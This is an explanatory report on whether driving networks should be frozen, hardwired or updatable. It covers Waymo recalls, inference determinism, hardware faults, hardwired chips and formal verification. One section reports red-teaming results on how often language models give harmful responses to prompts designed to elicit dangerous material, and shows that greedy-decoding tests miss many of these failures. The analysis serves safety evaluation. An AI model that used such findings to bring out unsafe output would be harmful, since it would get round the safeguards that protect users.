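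Letting the network adapt as it drives has so far solved only part of the problem. Fang and colleagues tested a method that adjusts an average of 0.11 percent of a network's weights during driving, using only what the car has already observed. Under severe shifts such as heavy sensor noise, it recovered on average 36.4 percent of the lost path accuracy and reversed 30.0 percent of the increase in collisions. The method rejects any adjustment that would have made the network worse at predicting the car's recent movement, but it does not directly check whether the adjustment makes a collision more likely. Adapting the network also gives up the main benefit of freezing it, because the network on the road is not quite the one engineers tested.

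### Testing one output out of many

Joshi and colleagues argue that determinism can make tests of generative models misleading. Greedy decoding, the usual way to make a language model's output repeatable, always picks the most probable next word, so it produces only one of many possible responses. If that response is harmless, the test shows no risk, even if the model would sometimes produce a harmful response under random sampling.

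Suppose that each randomly sampled response to a prompt has a probability q of being harmful. The chance of at least one harmful response in k independent samples is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If q is 0.01, the chance is about 15 percent over 16 samples. A greedy test of the same prompt could report zero.

The paper estimates the size of this gap by testing seven models on prompts designed to elicit dangerous material, such as instructions for making weapons. Each model gives one greedy response to each prompt and eight random ones at a temperature of 0.7. The random test counts as a failure if any of the eight responses is harmful. The table shows four of the models, and its last column gives the difference between the two failure rates as a share of the random rate.

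| Model | Greedy response harmful | At least one of eight random responses harmful | Share of failures missed by greedy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 55% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 32% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | 89% |

The models that look safest in the greedy test have the largest share of hidden failures. Taalas builds Llama 3.1 8B into its chip, so the result is directly relevant to hardwired networks.

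The paper describes these results as coming from "our simulations", so they are better evidence that the effect is possible than of its exact size. The comparison also gives the random mode eight chances to fail and the greedy mode only one. If every prompt were equally risky, a 32 percent chance of at least one failure in eight responses would mean a 4.7 percent chance for each response, slightly below Llama's greedy result. Much of the gap between the modes could therefore come from the number of attempts.

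Supporters of determinism can also reply that if a product always uses greedy decoding, a greedy test examines the system people will actually use, since they never see the responses that random sampling would have produced. The definitions in Joshi and colleagues support this, because the risk of a greedy system is the share of prompts to which its greedy response is harmful. The paper shows that a maker should not test a model in one mode and sell it in another.

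A system can be repeatable without using greedy decoding. Joshi and colleagues give figures, again partly simulated, in which Llama 3.1 8B solves 62 percent of reasoning problems with greedy decoding and 73 percent when it can draw on 16 random attempts. A program can generate those attempts from a fixed list of pseudo-random numbers, so the same problem always produces the same 16 attempts and the same answer. Engineers would then test that whole procedure.

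The reply holds only if the product reproduces the tested calculation exactly. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two candidate words with probabilities of 0.500 and 0.499. A tiny difference in rounding can reverse their order, and the rest of the response may then change. A model that uses greedy decoding in both the laboratory and the car could therefore still produce an output in the car that nobody saw in the laboratory.

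Greedy decoding also doesn't remove variation in the input. Joshi and colleagues report that models which seem perfectly reliable on standard prompts often fail when someone rewords the prompts. An attacker who cannot ask for another random response can rephrase the question, and a car never meets exactly the same scene twice. The second most probable response for one scene may be the most probable for a slightly different one. Engineers therefore need to test a greedy planner on many variations of each scene. Random sampling can still help them choose those variations by showing which dangerous responses are close to becoming the most probable.

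## The argument that safety depends on being able to update

A car will eventually meet a variation of a scene that its engineers did not think of, no matter how many they tested. Supporters of updatable networks conclude that safety depends largely on whether the maker then notices the failure, corrects it and installs the correction in every car. If the weights are permanent, the detector will keep missing the road worker even after the maker learns of the problem.

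### Hazards that only a fleet will find

If a hazard comes up once in a million trips, engineers would need about three million trips to have a 95 percent chance of meeting it at least once. A test programme that makes 1,000 trips a week would take 58 years to make that many. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was providing more than 250,000 paid trips a week in May 2025, according to FOX Business' *Waymo recalls 1,200 driverless vehicles for software update*. At that rate, three million trips would take 12 weeks.

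Some hazards are also hard to foresee. In one collision, a Waymo car was following a police officer's directions at a junction when something briefly hid the officer from view. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo finished updating its cars to respond better to manual traffic control on 6 November 2026.

When cars run the same software, a failure in one is evidence that the others could fail the same way. In October 2025, NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, opened an investigation into about 2,000 Waymo cars after one of them illegally passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The regulator thought similar incidents were highly likely, according to CBT News' *Waymo faces NHTSA probe after passing stopped school bus*.

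Waymo's recalls show how well updating works in practice. A US recall is a formal notice that a vehicle has a safety defect. The company must describe the defect and the remedy, which can be a software update, in a report to NHTSA. Waymo owns every car in the four recalls below and knows which software each one runs, so it does not have to wait for owners to accept an update. A company that sells its cars would probably be slower.

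### Gates and chains

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) concerns cars that hit gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA cited seven collisions when it began investigating in May 2024, the earliest from December 2022, and Waymo later reported nine more. None caused an injury. Waymo had already identified such barriers as a weakness and was working on updates. It released the last update on 7 November 2024 and had installed it in every car by 26 December, almost 25 months after the earliest of those seven collisions.

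Waymo reports that this release "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but does not claim that it ended them. The last collision in the report happened on 11 December 2024, while Waymo was still installing the update, and the company does not say whether that car already had it.

Waymo also does not say whether learned weights were at fault. The report's entry for the cause is "not reported", and Waymo attributes the collisions to the way the software detected the barrier or responded to it. That description would fit either a neural network that failed to detect a thin chain or a hand-written rule that made the car ignore one.

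### Stopped school buses

An update caused the next fault. In Texas, as in other states, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm. Waymo's cars had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the feature caused no problems around school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes drove on because its software determined that the car was in the bus's way.

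Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. Engineers traced the fault in October, and every car had a correction by 17 November. The process took eight weeks, compared with 25 months for the gates. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

Driving software often uses neural networks for this kind of prediction, but Waymo does not say whether the August release changed learned weights, other code or both. The new prediction method may have been more accurate than the old one, and the feature for making way had not changed. The danger came from combining the two, so engineers who tested each separately could have missed it.

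The correction did not end the incidents. Austin's school district counted 19 illegal passes in the school year that began in August 2025, according to a letter published by NHTSA. Five happened after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place, although some of those cars may not have been updated yet. In December, Waymo said it believed its fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

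In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's software fix was adequate in 2,895 cars, because most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the two months before a fix and 30 in the ten months after it, most would have come afterwards, but the monthly rate would have fallen from ten to three. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

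At least one later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account is preliminary and comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the NTSB, the US accident investigator. Better software might not have needed the assistant's help, but correcting the feature for making way would not have prevented the assistant's mistake.

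### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). It detected the water, slowed down and kept going. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company responded the same day by using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding.

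The car had detected the water, so the fault was in its response. Waymo does not say whether a network or a written rule chose that response. The company was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May, and NHTSA told it to file an amended report describing that remedy.

The same spring, Waymo's cars drove into freeway roadworks. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put new precautions in place. On 18 May, seven more cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and updated the software in all its driverless cars between 16 and 29 June. It says the cars in the May incidents may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards,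 failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. Again, either problem could involve learned weights or ordinary code.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. California barred Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November. The state's motor-vehicle department said it did so because the company's cars had repeatedly driven into roadworks despite its corrective actions, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and issued another recall, for 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal reports that nobody was hurt and that the company was still working on a remedy. The June update may have missed part of the original fault, or a different fault may have produced the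 same behaviour.

### Restricting the cars and correcting the software

The table compares the four cases. Times run from the first known incident unless stated otherwise. Recall dates would be misleading, because Waymo filed the recall for gates and chains more than four months after it finished installing the update.

| Fault | Vehicles | Time until Waymo restricted driving | Time until every car had new software | Result |
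|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains | 1,212 | No restriction reported | Almost 25 months | Fewer collisions expected, according to Waymo |
| Stopped school buses | 3,067 | No restriction reported | 8 weeks | Incidents continued |
| Flooded roads | 3,791 | Same day | No final remedy when Waymo filed its report | Interim restrictions only |
| Freeway roadworks | 3,871 | One day after the May incidents | 11 weeks | Similar incidents from October |

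Waymo's fastest response was to restrict where its cars could go. A maker could do the same with a hardwired network if it could still change the car's maps or operating limits. The flood recall is therefore a good argument for being able to change something in the car, but a weaker one for changing the network's weights.

Restricting where or when cars operate helps only if the hazard is confined to a recognisable place or time. A company can keep its cars off freeways, and it could suspend service near schools when buses are running. But it cannot avoid people in reflective clothing, who may be on any street, so it would have to improve how its cars detect them.

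None of the four reports establishes that learned weights were at fault. The recalls are a reason to keep driving software updatable, but they do not show how often a maker would need to retrain a network or how well retraining would work.

### Flaws that attackers find

An attacker can make a harmless software error dangerous without any change to the car or the road. In Pai's formula, a failure counts in proportion to how often its input comes up. A message that crashes a car's communications software may never arrive by chance, so its probability is close to zero, and years of failure-free driving would not reveal the flaw. But an attacker who discovers the message can send it to every car they can reach.

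AI has made such flaws easier to find. Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times the figure for the previous year, according to *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026). Criminals are also using increasingly sophisticated AI techniques, including language models that reverse-engineer security patches, according to a Google report cited in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026). By working out what a patch corrects, an attacker can learn how to attack systems that do not have it yet. A car that cannot receive the patch may therefore be in more danger after the patch is released than before.

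Many of these flaws are in ordinary software, such as the code that handles the car's internet connection, and a maker can patch them without changing the neural network's frozen weights. But correcting a weakness in the network itself, such as one that an adversarial sticker exploits, may require new weights.

### Updates that cause harm

Critics of frequent updates can point to the school bus fault, which Waymo's cars would not have acquired if the company had frozen its software in July 2025. But the cars might still have driven into freeway roadworks, since the recall for that problem covers software going back to March 2022.

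Makers can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it in a few cars first. Waymo rolled out its school-bus correction in stages over 12 days. But a few cars are unlikely to reveal a rare fault that the update introduces, so the maker may find it only after updating the whole fleet. Suppose an update causes an error once in 10,000 days of driving by one car. If 30 cars try the update for a week, the chance that the error will appear is only about 2 percent. In a fleet of 3,000, it would appear about every three days.

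A defect can also stay hidden for months. On 11 November 2026, an outage interrupted email and other Microsoft services around the world. Microsoft traced the outage partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, Grantham-Philips and colleagues report. Six days later, Apple blamed an internal update for disruption to several of its services.

An outage at the US National Security Agency on the same day is more directly linked to urgent patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems did not "come back up" because of patching that followed an alert about flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. The agency mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance. Microsoft has not said what its fix was for, so its outage is evidence that updates can fail, but not that hurried security work caused the failure. The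 government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages.

An update that leaves a car running a mixture of software versions could be dangerous, which is worse than one that stops it from starting. If the new network reports distances in metres and an old planner reads them as feet, the planner will treat a pedestrian 30 metres away as if she were only 9 metres away. The opposite error would more than triple her apparent distance. The car therefore has to check that its software versions are compatible before it drives, and the maker needs a way to restore the previous version.

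These risks alone do not make updating worse than leaving a fault in place. Suppose a known fault causes one incident a week and the cars will remain in use for 500 weeks. If the maker never corrects it, it will cause about 500 incidents. Now suppose each correction removes the fault it targets but has a 50% chance of introducing another that causes incidents just as often, and the maker takes eight weeks to correct each new fault. All the new faults together would then cause an average of only eight incidents. The calculation favours updating because the maker can correct its own mistakes. It is too optimistic if corrections work as imperfectly as some of Waymo's did, and it does not justify an update that only adds a feature, since that removes no existing danger.

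The argument also assumes that a bad update causes harm gradually. An attacker who gained control of the update system could change every car at once, which nobody could do with a sticker on a road sign. Makers digitally sign updates with a secret key, and cars reject any file without a valid signature. This protection fails if an attacker steals the key or finds a flaw in the signature check. Hardwired weights would prevent the attacker from replacing the network, but not from changing the software that decides how the car acts on the network's output.

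## How far hardware can make inference repeatable or permanent

A computer can run a frozen network twice on the same input and get different outputs. Engineers can prevent most of this variation, usually by giving up some speed, and can detect most hardware faults by using extra chip area or power. Hardwiring the network makes its weights permanent, but in the designs so far, other parts of the system remain as changeable as before.

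### Why the order of addition matters

Most networks calculate in floating point, a format like scientific notation that keeps a limited number of digits and a separate exponent. Double precision keeps about 16 decimal digits, so two sums that should be equal can differ:

(10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 = 1

10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) = 0

In the second sum, the computer first adds 1 to −10²⁰. The exact result needs 20 digits, so the computer rounds it back to −10²⁰ and the 1 disappears. Neural networks often use formats that keep only two or three significant digits and round far more coarsely.

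Large networks usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which divide a long sum among many cores and then combine the partial results, a method called parallel reduction. If each core adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on which core is fastest, and the result may change from run to run. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) shows that language models rarely add this way during inference, so it mostly doesn't explain their unrepeatable output, although many engineers think it does. When a GPU multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times, every result was identical to the last bit.

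### How other users change the answer

The main cause is batch size. A server handles several users' requests together, in a batch, and its software divides up each sum in whatever way is fastest for that batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding a, b, c and d on a chip with two cores. If there is only one such sum, the cores share it and calculate (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four, each core takes whole sums and calculates each as ((a + b) + c) + d. Someone who sends the same prompt twice cannot know how many other people were using the server each time, so the change in output looks random.

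The results usually differ only in the last digits, but that is enough to change which of two nearly tied words ranks higher, as in the example from Joshi and colleagues. Thinking Machines Lab gave the language model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most probable next word, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 words or word fragments, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab switched to routines that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

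Inference is easier to make repeatable in a car than on a server. A car has its own computer and a fixed number of cameras, so the batch size need not change. The batch size can still vary if one network finds objects and a second classifies them all in a single batch. The number of cyclists nearby could then alter the arithmetic for the road worker, although this would matter only if her score were very close to the detection threshold. Engineers can avoid the problem by fixing the batch size and filling the empty places with blank inputs.

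### Different chips, compilers and random numbers

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports bit-identical results on NVIDIA GPUs when the chip model, software versions, number format and number of chips sharing each calculation all stayed the same. A different chip may split up sums differently. A new version of the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, may merge a multiplication and an addition into one step that rounds once instead of twice. If a carmaker replaces a discontinued processor during a car's production run, the later cars may behave slightly differently.

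A random-number generator starts from a value called a seed. Reusing the same seed is not enough to make random sampling repeatable if the server assigns random numbers by position in the batch, because a request may move to another position. Zhao and colleagues therefore tie the generator to the request.

### What repeatable arithmetic costs

Routines that always add in the same order are slower because they cannot use the fastest method for each batch. Thinking Machines Lab measured the slowdown by generating 1,000 texts of about 100 words or word fragments each with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The standard software took 26 seconds and the first repeatable version took 55. An improved version took 42 seconds, 62 percent longer than the standard software. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later reduced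 the slowdown to about 34 percent.

Other measured slowdowns range from slight to severe. *EigenAI* (2026) reports about 1.8 percent extra delay with specially written routines on one generation of GPU. Zhao and colleagues found that a fixed order of addition increased the time for one step of a 32-request batch from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. Their own method, which keeps most of the fast routines and pads every batch to the same size, took 32.6 milliseconds. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that making just one of a server's 11 requests repeatable cut the output of the whole batch by 56 percent.

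These tests used different models and workloads, so their figures are not directly comparable, and none involved a car. The slowdown may not matter if a car's computer has spare capacity. Otherwise, the maker needs a faster chip or a smaller network, and a smaller network may miss more pedestrians.

Repeatable modes also don't always work. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, on one GPU. They varied the batch and how the software split long prompts and reused earlier results, then compared the model's scores for every possible next word. The table shows how many of 784 comparisons matched to the last bit. Where there are two figures, the result depended on which of two routines the program used for attention, the step that relates each word to the words before it.

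| Software | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, standard | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, repeatable mode | 784 with both | 209 or 447 |
| SGLang, standard | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, repeatable mode | 784 or 402 | 291 or 338 |
| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

A mismatch in the scores may not change the chosen word, and Qin and colleagues do not consider every mismatch a bug. But the results show that a repeatable mode that works for one model may fail for another, so engineers have to test the model they intend to use.

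Qin and colleagues wrote Vosti, an inference program with a computer-checked proof that it is deterministic. They define inference as deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and the same random-number state give identical scores and words at every position that both runs reach. They point out that a program that always returned zero would also meet this definition. The proof is about 65,000 lines long, for a program of 14,000 lines. It assumes that the compiler and the GPU work correctly, and it covers one fixed configuration on a single GPU.

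### Using whole numbers

Integer arithmetic removes the problem because adding integers involves no rounding, so every order gives the same total as long as the total fits in the space available. If the weights and inputs are 8-bit integers, from −128 to 127, each product is at most 16,384, and a 32-bit total can hold the sum of about 131,000 such products, more than most layers need.

Engineers have to round each trained weight to one of 256 values, which makes the network less accurate. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) cites research in which 8-bit versions of networks stayed within 1 to 2 percent of the original accuracy on most tasks. That is an average, and the loss could be much larger for rare cases such as the road worker. Because rounding changes the function the network computes, engineers have to test the rounded version.

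Storing the weights as integers does not by itself make outputs repeatable, because many programs convert them back to floating point before calculating. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* traces varying outputs to particular conversion routines, and the same model gave repeatable outputs with other routines. Some steps, such as the exponentials in attention, also have no exact integer form, so engineers have to approximate them.

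### Guaranteeing the time as well as the answer

Qin and colleagues' definition compares only the outputs that both runs produce, so a program could satisfy it without ever finishing. Timing determinism needs separate measures. The FAA warns that on an ordinary processor, tasks on neighbouring cores can cause delays. Fetching a number also takes longer if it isn't already in the cache, a small, fast memory close to the cores.

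Static scheduling avoids this. The compiler decides in advance which circuit will do each operation and in which clock cycle, so no operation has to wait unexpectedly. Li cites Groq, a chip company that uses this approach. If a network needs five million cycles on a chip running at 500 MHz, it takes 10 milliseconds every time.

The compiler can do this only if the amount of work is known beforehand. That is simple for a detector, which does the same calculations on every image, but a language model may write 20 words or 500. At one millisecond per word, that takes 20 milliseconds or half a second. The maker can limit the length, but must then decide what the car should do with an unfinished plan. The guarantee also covers only the chip, so the camera, the operating system and the program that applies the brakes each need their own time limits.

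### When a stored weight changes by itself

Even if the arithmetic and timing are fixed, a hardware fault can alter the weights. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) lists low supply voltage, ageing and radiation among the causes of flipped bits in memory. Attackers can also flip bits with RowHammer, which disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbours.

The damage depends on which bit flips. In the usual 8-bit format, the weight 5 is 00000101. Flipping the last bit changes the weight to 4, which will rarely matter, but flipping the first bit changes it to −123. In one of Rahaman and colleagues' tests, 500 flips chosen by an attack program reduced an image classifier's accuracy to 10.1 percent on ten categories, about the same as guessing.

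The usual protection is an error-correcting code, which stores extra check bits calculated from the data. A common version adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, so it needs an eighth more memory. It can correct one flipped bit in each group and detect two. Rahaman and colleagues avoid the extra memory by hiding the check bits in the least important bits of less sensitive weights. This restored the attacked classifier to 94.9 percent accuracy. A simpler version, which checks weights as the chip loads them, added 0.41 percent to the area of a small test design. The method assumes that faults do not affect the weights that hold the check bits. It also changes those weights slightly, so engineers should apply it before the final tests.

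Freezing makes the weights easier to check. Since they should never change, the car can recompute their hash at every start and reload a clean copy if the hash doesn't match the original.

### Why makers avoid duplicating the whole chip

Error-correcting codes protect stored numbers but not the circuits that multiply them. Many safety processors therefore run the same instructions on two cores, and a circuit compares the results. This is practical for a small control processor. But an AI accelerator, a chip built to run neural networks, consists largely of arithmetic circuits and memory, so duplicating all of it nearly doubles its area and power.

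Taalas hardwired Llama 3.1 8B onto a chip called the HC1. According to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, the chip measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest that current equipment can print, and its card uses about 200 watts. A duplicate would need a second chip and about 200 more watts, without adding computing capacity.

Running each image twice on the same chip needs no extra hardware, but it halves the speed and can miss permanent faults, because both runs use the same broken circuit. A checksum costs much less. Most of a network's work consists of multiplying a table of weights W by a list of inputs x to get a list of outputs y. If c is the list of column totals of W, then

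y₁ + y₂ + … + yₘ = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the main calculation takes 16.8 million multiplications and the check adds only 4,096. Because the weights are frozen, engineers can calculate the column totals once, before release. In whole-number arithmetic, the two sides must match exactly. In floating point, they differ slightly even on a working chip, so engineers must allow a tolerance, which can hide small faults. The check also misses two errors that cancel out, and the network's other steps need separate checks.

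### What is permanent in the HC1

Hardwiring protects the weights from flipped bits and unauthorised changes. The Next Platform reports that the HC1 holds them in mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents the factory sets when it makes the chip's metal wiring. The chip also has rewritable memory, which holds intermediate results for the text so far and any low-rank adapters users have added.

Even a small adapter can make a large difference. It changes the output of a hardwired table of weights W from Wx to Wx + B(Ax), where x is the input and A and B are much smaller tables. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, a typical adapter might have 131,072 weights, less than 1 percent as many as W, yet it can alter every output of the layer. To make the HC1 behave as a frozen network, a maker would therefore have to lock the adapter memory and still protect it against flipped bits.

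The HC1 may be well suited to repeatable inference. According to The Next Platform, it can respond quickly without grouping requests into batches. Running it that way would remove the main cause of variation on servers. But Taalas keeps the chip's internal design secret and has not published a test of whether its outputs repeat bit for bit.

The network in the chip also differs from the original Llama 3.1 8B. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas's announcement of the HC1, Bajic says the chip uses 3-bit and 6-bit weights, which cause some loss of quality. A 3-bit weight can take only eight values. Tests of the original model are therefore weak evidence about the chip, which needs its own tests.

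Changing the model means making a new chip, although SiliconANGLE reports that only two of the chip's more than 100 layers differ between models. Taalas says it can turn a new set of weights into working hardware in two months. Waymo took about two months to trace its school-bus fault, correct it and update every car. Fixing a hardwired network would take longer, because the two months would begin only after the maker had trained a new network, and workshops would then have to fit the new chip in each car.

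### Hardwired image networks

The detector in a car is much smaller than a language model, so hardwiring it may be more practical. In *HaShiFlex*, Herbst, Pellauer and Reda (2025) designed a chip that hardwires every layer of MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, except the last. They round each hardwired weight to a power of two, so multiplying by it only shifts the binary digits, which the chip can do with wires alone. Every addition has its own circuit, so the order of addition cannot change.

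The design would process 1.21 million images a second, or 4 million if the last layer were hardwired too. Eight cameras each taking 30 images a second produce only 240, so a car could keep that layer changeable and still process every image. But the last layer can use only the information that the earlier layers pass on. If they discard what distinguishes the road worker from the background, retraining the last layer will not make her detectable.

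### The Immutable Tensor Architecture

Li's proposal also turns each weight of a language model into a circuit. To multiply a number by 7, for example, the chip shifts it left three binary places, which multiplies it by 8, and then subtracts the original number. In Li's simulation, a circuit built for one particular weight needs 243 logic gates, compared with 1,180 for a general-purpose one.

Li then built prototypes on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. A single hardwired unit with 64 inputs used 788 of the chip's logic cells instead of 1,425, a much smaller saving than in the simulation. A complete small network did not fit because it needed more than three times as many cells as the FPGA had. It also needed 15 times as many as a conventional version, which can reuse the same multipliers for different weights. Li concludes that the approach needs custom chips.

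The energy figures are less certain. Li's modelling predicts a fiftyfold saving for the chip itself, which the FPGA could not test, and a ten- to fifteenfold saving for the whole system. The area estimates look optimistic. Li calculates that the weights of a model with 1.1 billion parameters would take up 528 square millimetres before any wiring between them, but projects a finished chip of only 520 square millimetres.

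Even if the chip works as planned, it would run only part of the model. A host computer stores the text so far, calculates attention and picks each word. Its owner can change the host's software, choose random sampling or replace the processor, and any of these could change the output even though every weight stays fixed. The chip and the host must also exchange results at each of the model's 32 layers for every word.

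The host also determines most of the timing. Li estimates 64 microseconds per word for the hardwired chip and 5 milliseconds for attention on a host with a dedicated accelerator, so even if the chip's timing were perfectly predictable, it would account for only about 1 percent of the total. On an ordinary laptop processor, attention would take 50 to 100 milliseconds.

Permanent weights also create a security problem. They produce the same pattern of power use each time, so an attacker who measures it over millions of cycles might be able to work out the weights. Li suggests varying the chip's clock at random as one defence, but that would make the chip's timing harder to guarantee.

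Li considers the design best for models that need replacing only every one to two years, and lists cars among the suitable uses because they need to save energy. Cars commonly stay on the road for more than ten years, so their owners would have to replace the chip several times or keep running an old model.

*Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes building networks out of materials such as nanostructured glass, which would compute by having light pass through them. This could be more permanent than the HC1 but less repeatable, because analogue signals contain noise and no two pieces of glass would be identical. Wright and colleagues expect such devices to still need programmable hardware beside them, which might also compensate for differences between the trained network and the physical one.

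### What a chip's safety certificate covers

No hardwired generative chip is known to hold a functional-safety certificate. Bajic did not mention one when announcing the HC1, and neither did AMD (2026) when announcing its purchase of Taalas. AMD plans to combine the technology with its data-centre processors, and data-centre customers rarely ask for such a certificate.

A chip can be certified under ISO 26262 without running any particular network. The assessor examines how the company developed the chip and how many of the possible hardware faults the chip can detect or tolerate. The certificate comes with conditions, such as running a self-test at every start, and the carmaker has to show that its car meets them. A chip with error-correcting memory and checked arithmetic could pass and still run a detector that misses a road worker every time it processes the same image.

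A certificate for the model would have to support a different claim, for example that the network detects pedestrians reliably enough throughout its operational design domain (ODD). Engineers would need evidence about the training data and the network's errors, which a chip assessor does not normally examine.

Hardwiring makes the weights part of the chip's design. The assessor could check that the metal layers match the weights file, and the factory would have to test each chip for defects that alter a weight. Together, these checks would show that the chip contains the intended network, but not that the network is good enough. A new model would change the metal layers, so the assessor would have to decide how much of the evidence for the old chip still applied.

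## How much can be proved about a frozen network

Unlike testing, formal verification can cover inputs that nobody has tried. It suits a frozen network because the network stays the same after the proof. Researchers have proved useful properties of small networks with a few inputs, such as those that advise aircraft on how to avoid each other. They can prove much less about a pedestrian detector, because the calculations can become too long and nobody has a mathematical definition of what a pedestrian looks like in an image.

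### Proving that small changes do not matter

Much of the research on image networks concerns robustness, the property that small changes to an input do not change its label. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define it for an image x and a distance ε, in effect as follows:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, label(x′) = label(x)

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is usually the largest change in any single pixel value. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps and ε is 1/255. Each value can then stay the same or move one step up or down. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so there are up to 3^3072 images within that distance, a number with 1,466 digits. A proof can cover all of these images, which are too many to test one by one.

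The network computes a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score. A verifier, the program that searches for a proof, therefore has to show that "pedestrian" has the highest score for every input in the set.

A robust network can still be wrong. If the detector labels the road worker in an image as background, a proof of robustness for that image would show that the detector also misses her in every image within ε of it.

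### Bounding and branching

Many networks consist of units that apply a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network with two such units is enough to show how a verifier works:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1

Suppose the system is safe as long as y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method calculates the range of each unit's output and adds the ranges. Each ReLU outputs a number between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to rule out an unsafe value such as 1.8, because it includes the case where both units output 1 together, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

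The verifier can get a better answer by splitting the problem at zero. If x is between −1 and 0, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives −x, so y is between 0 and 1. If x is between 0 and 1, the first unit gives x and the second gives 0, so y is again between 0 and 1. These two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1 and the system is safe. If the limit had been 0.8, the same procedure would have led to a counterexample at x = 1, where y is 1.

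Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools in this annual contest combine such splitting with a more careful way of calculating bounds. The tools bound each unit's output by a formula in x instead of two fixed numbers. In the example, ReLU(x) is never more than (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never more than (1 − x)/2. Adding the two formulas cancels x and gives y ≤ 1 without any splitting. In a larger network, the bounds from these formulas are usually somewhat loose, and the verifier has to split as well.

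### Why the work can double with every unit

If a ReLU unit's input keeps the same sign throughout the set, the verifier has only one case to check for that unit. Otherwise the unit is undecided, and the verifier may have to split the problem into two cases, one for each sign. Checking k undecided units can require 2^k combinations, which is about a million for 20 units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300.

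*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied 45 networks of 300 ReLU units each, built for an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its algorithm splits a unit into active and inactive cases only when it has to, and it could ignore many units. The paper proved, for example, that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does so if the other aircraft is close and on a collision course. These properties are more useful than robustness because they define what the advice should be.

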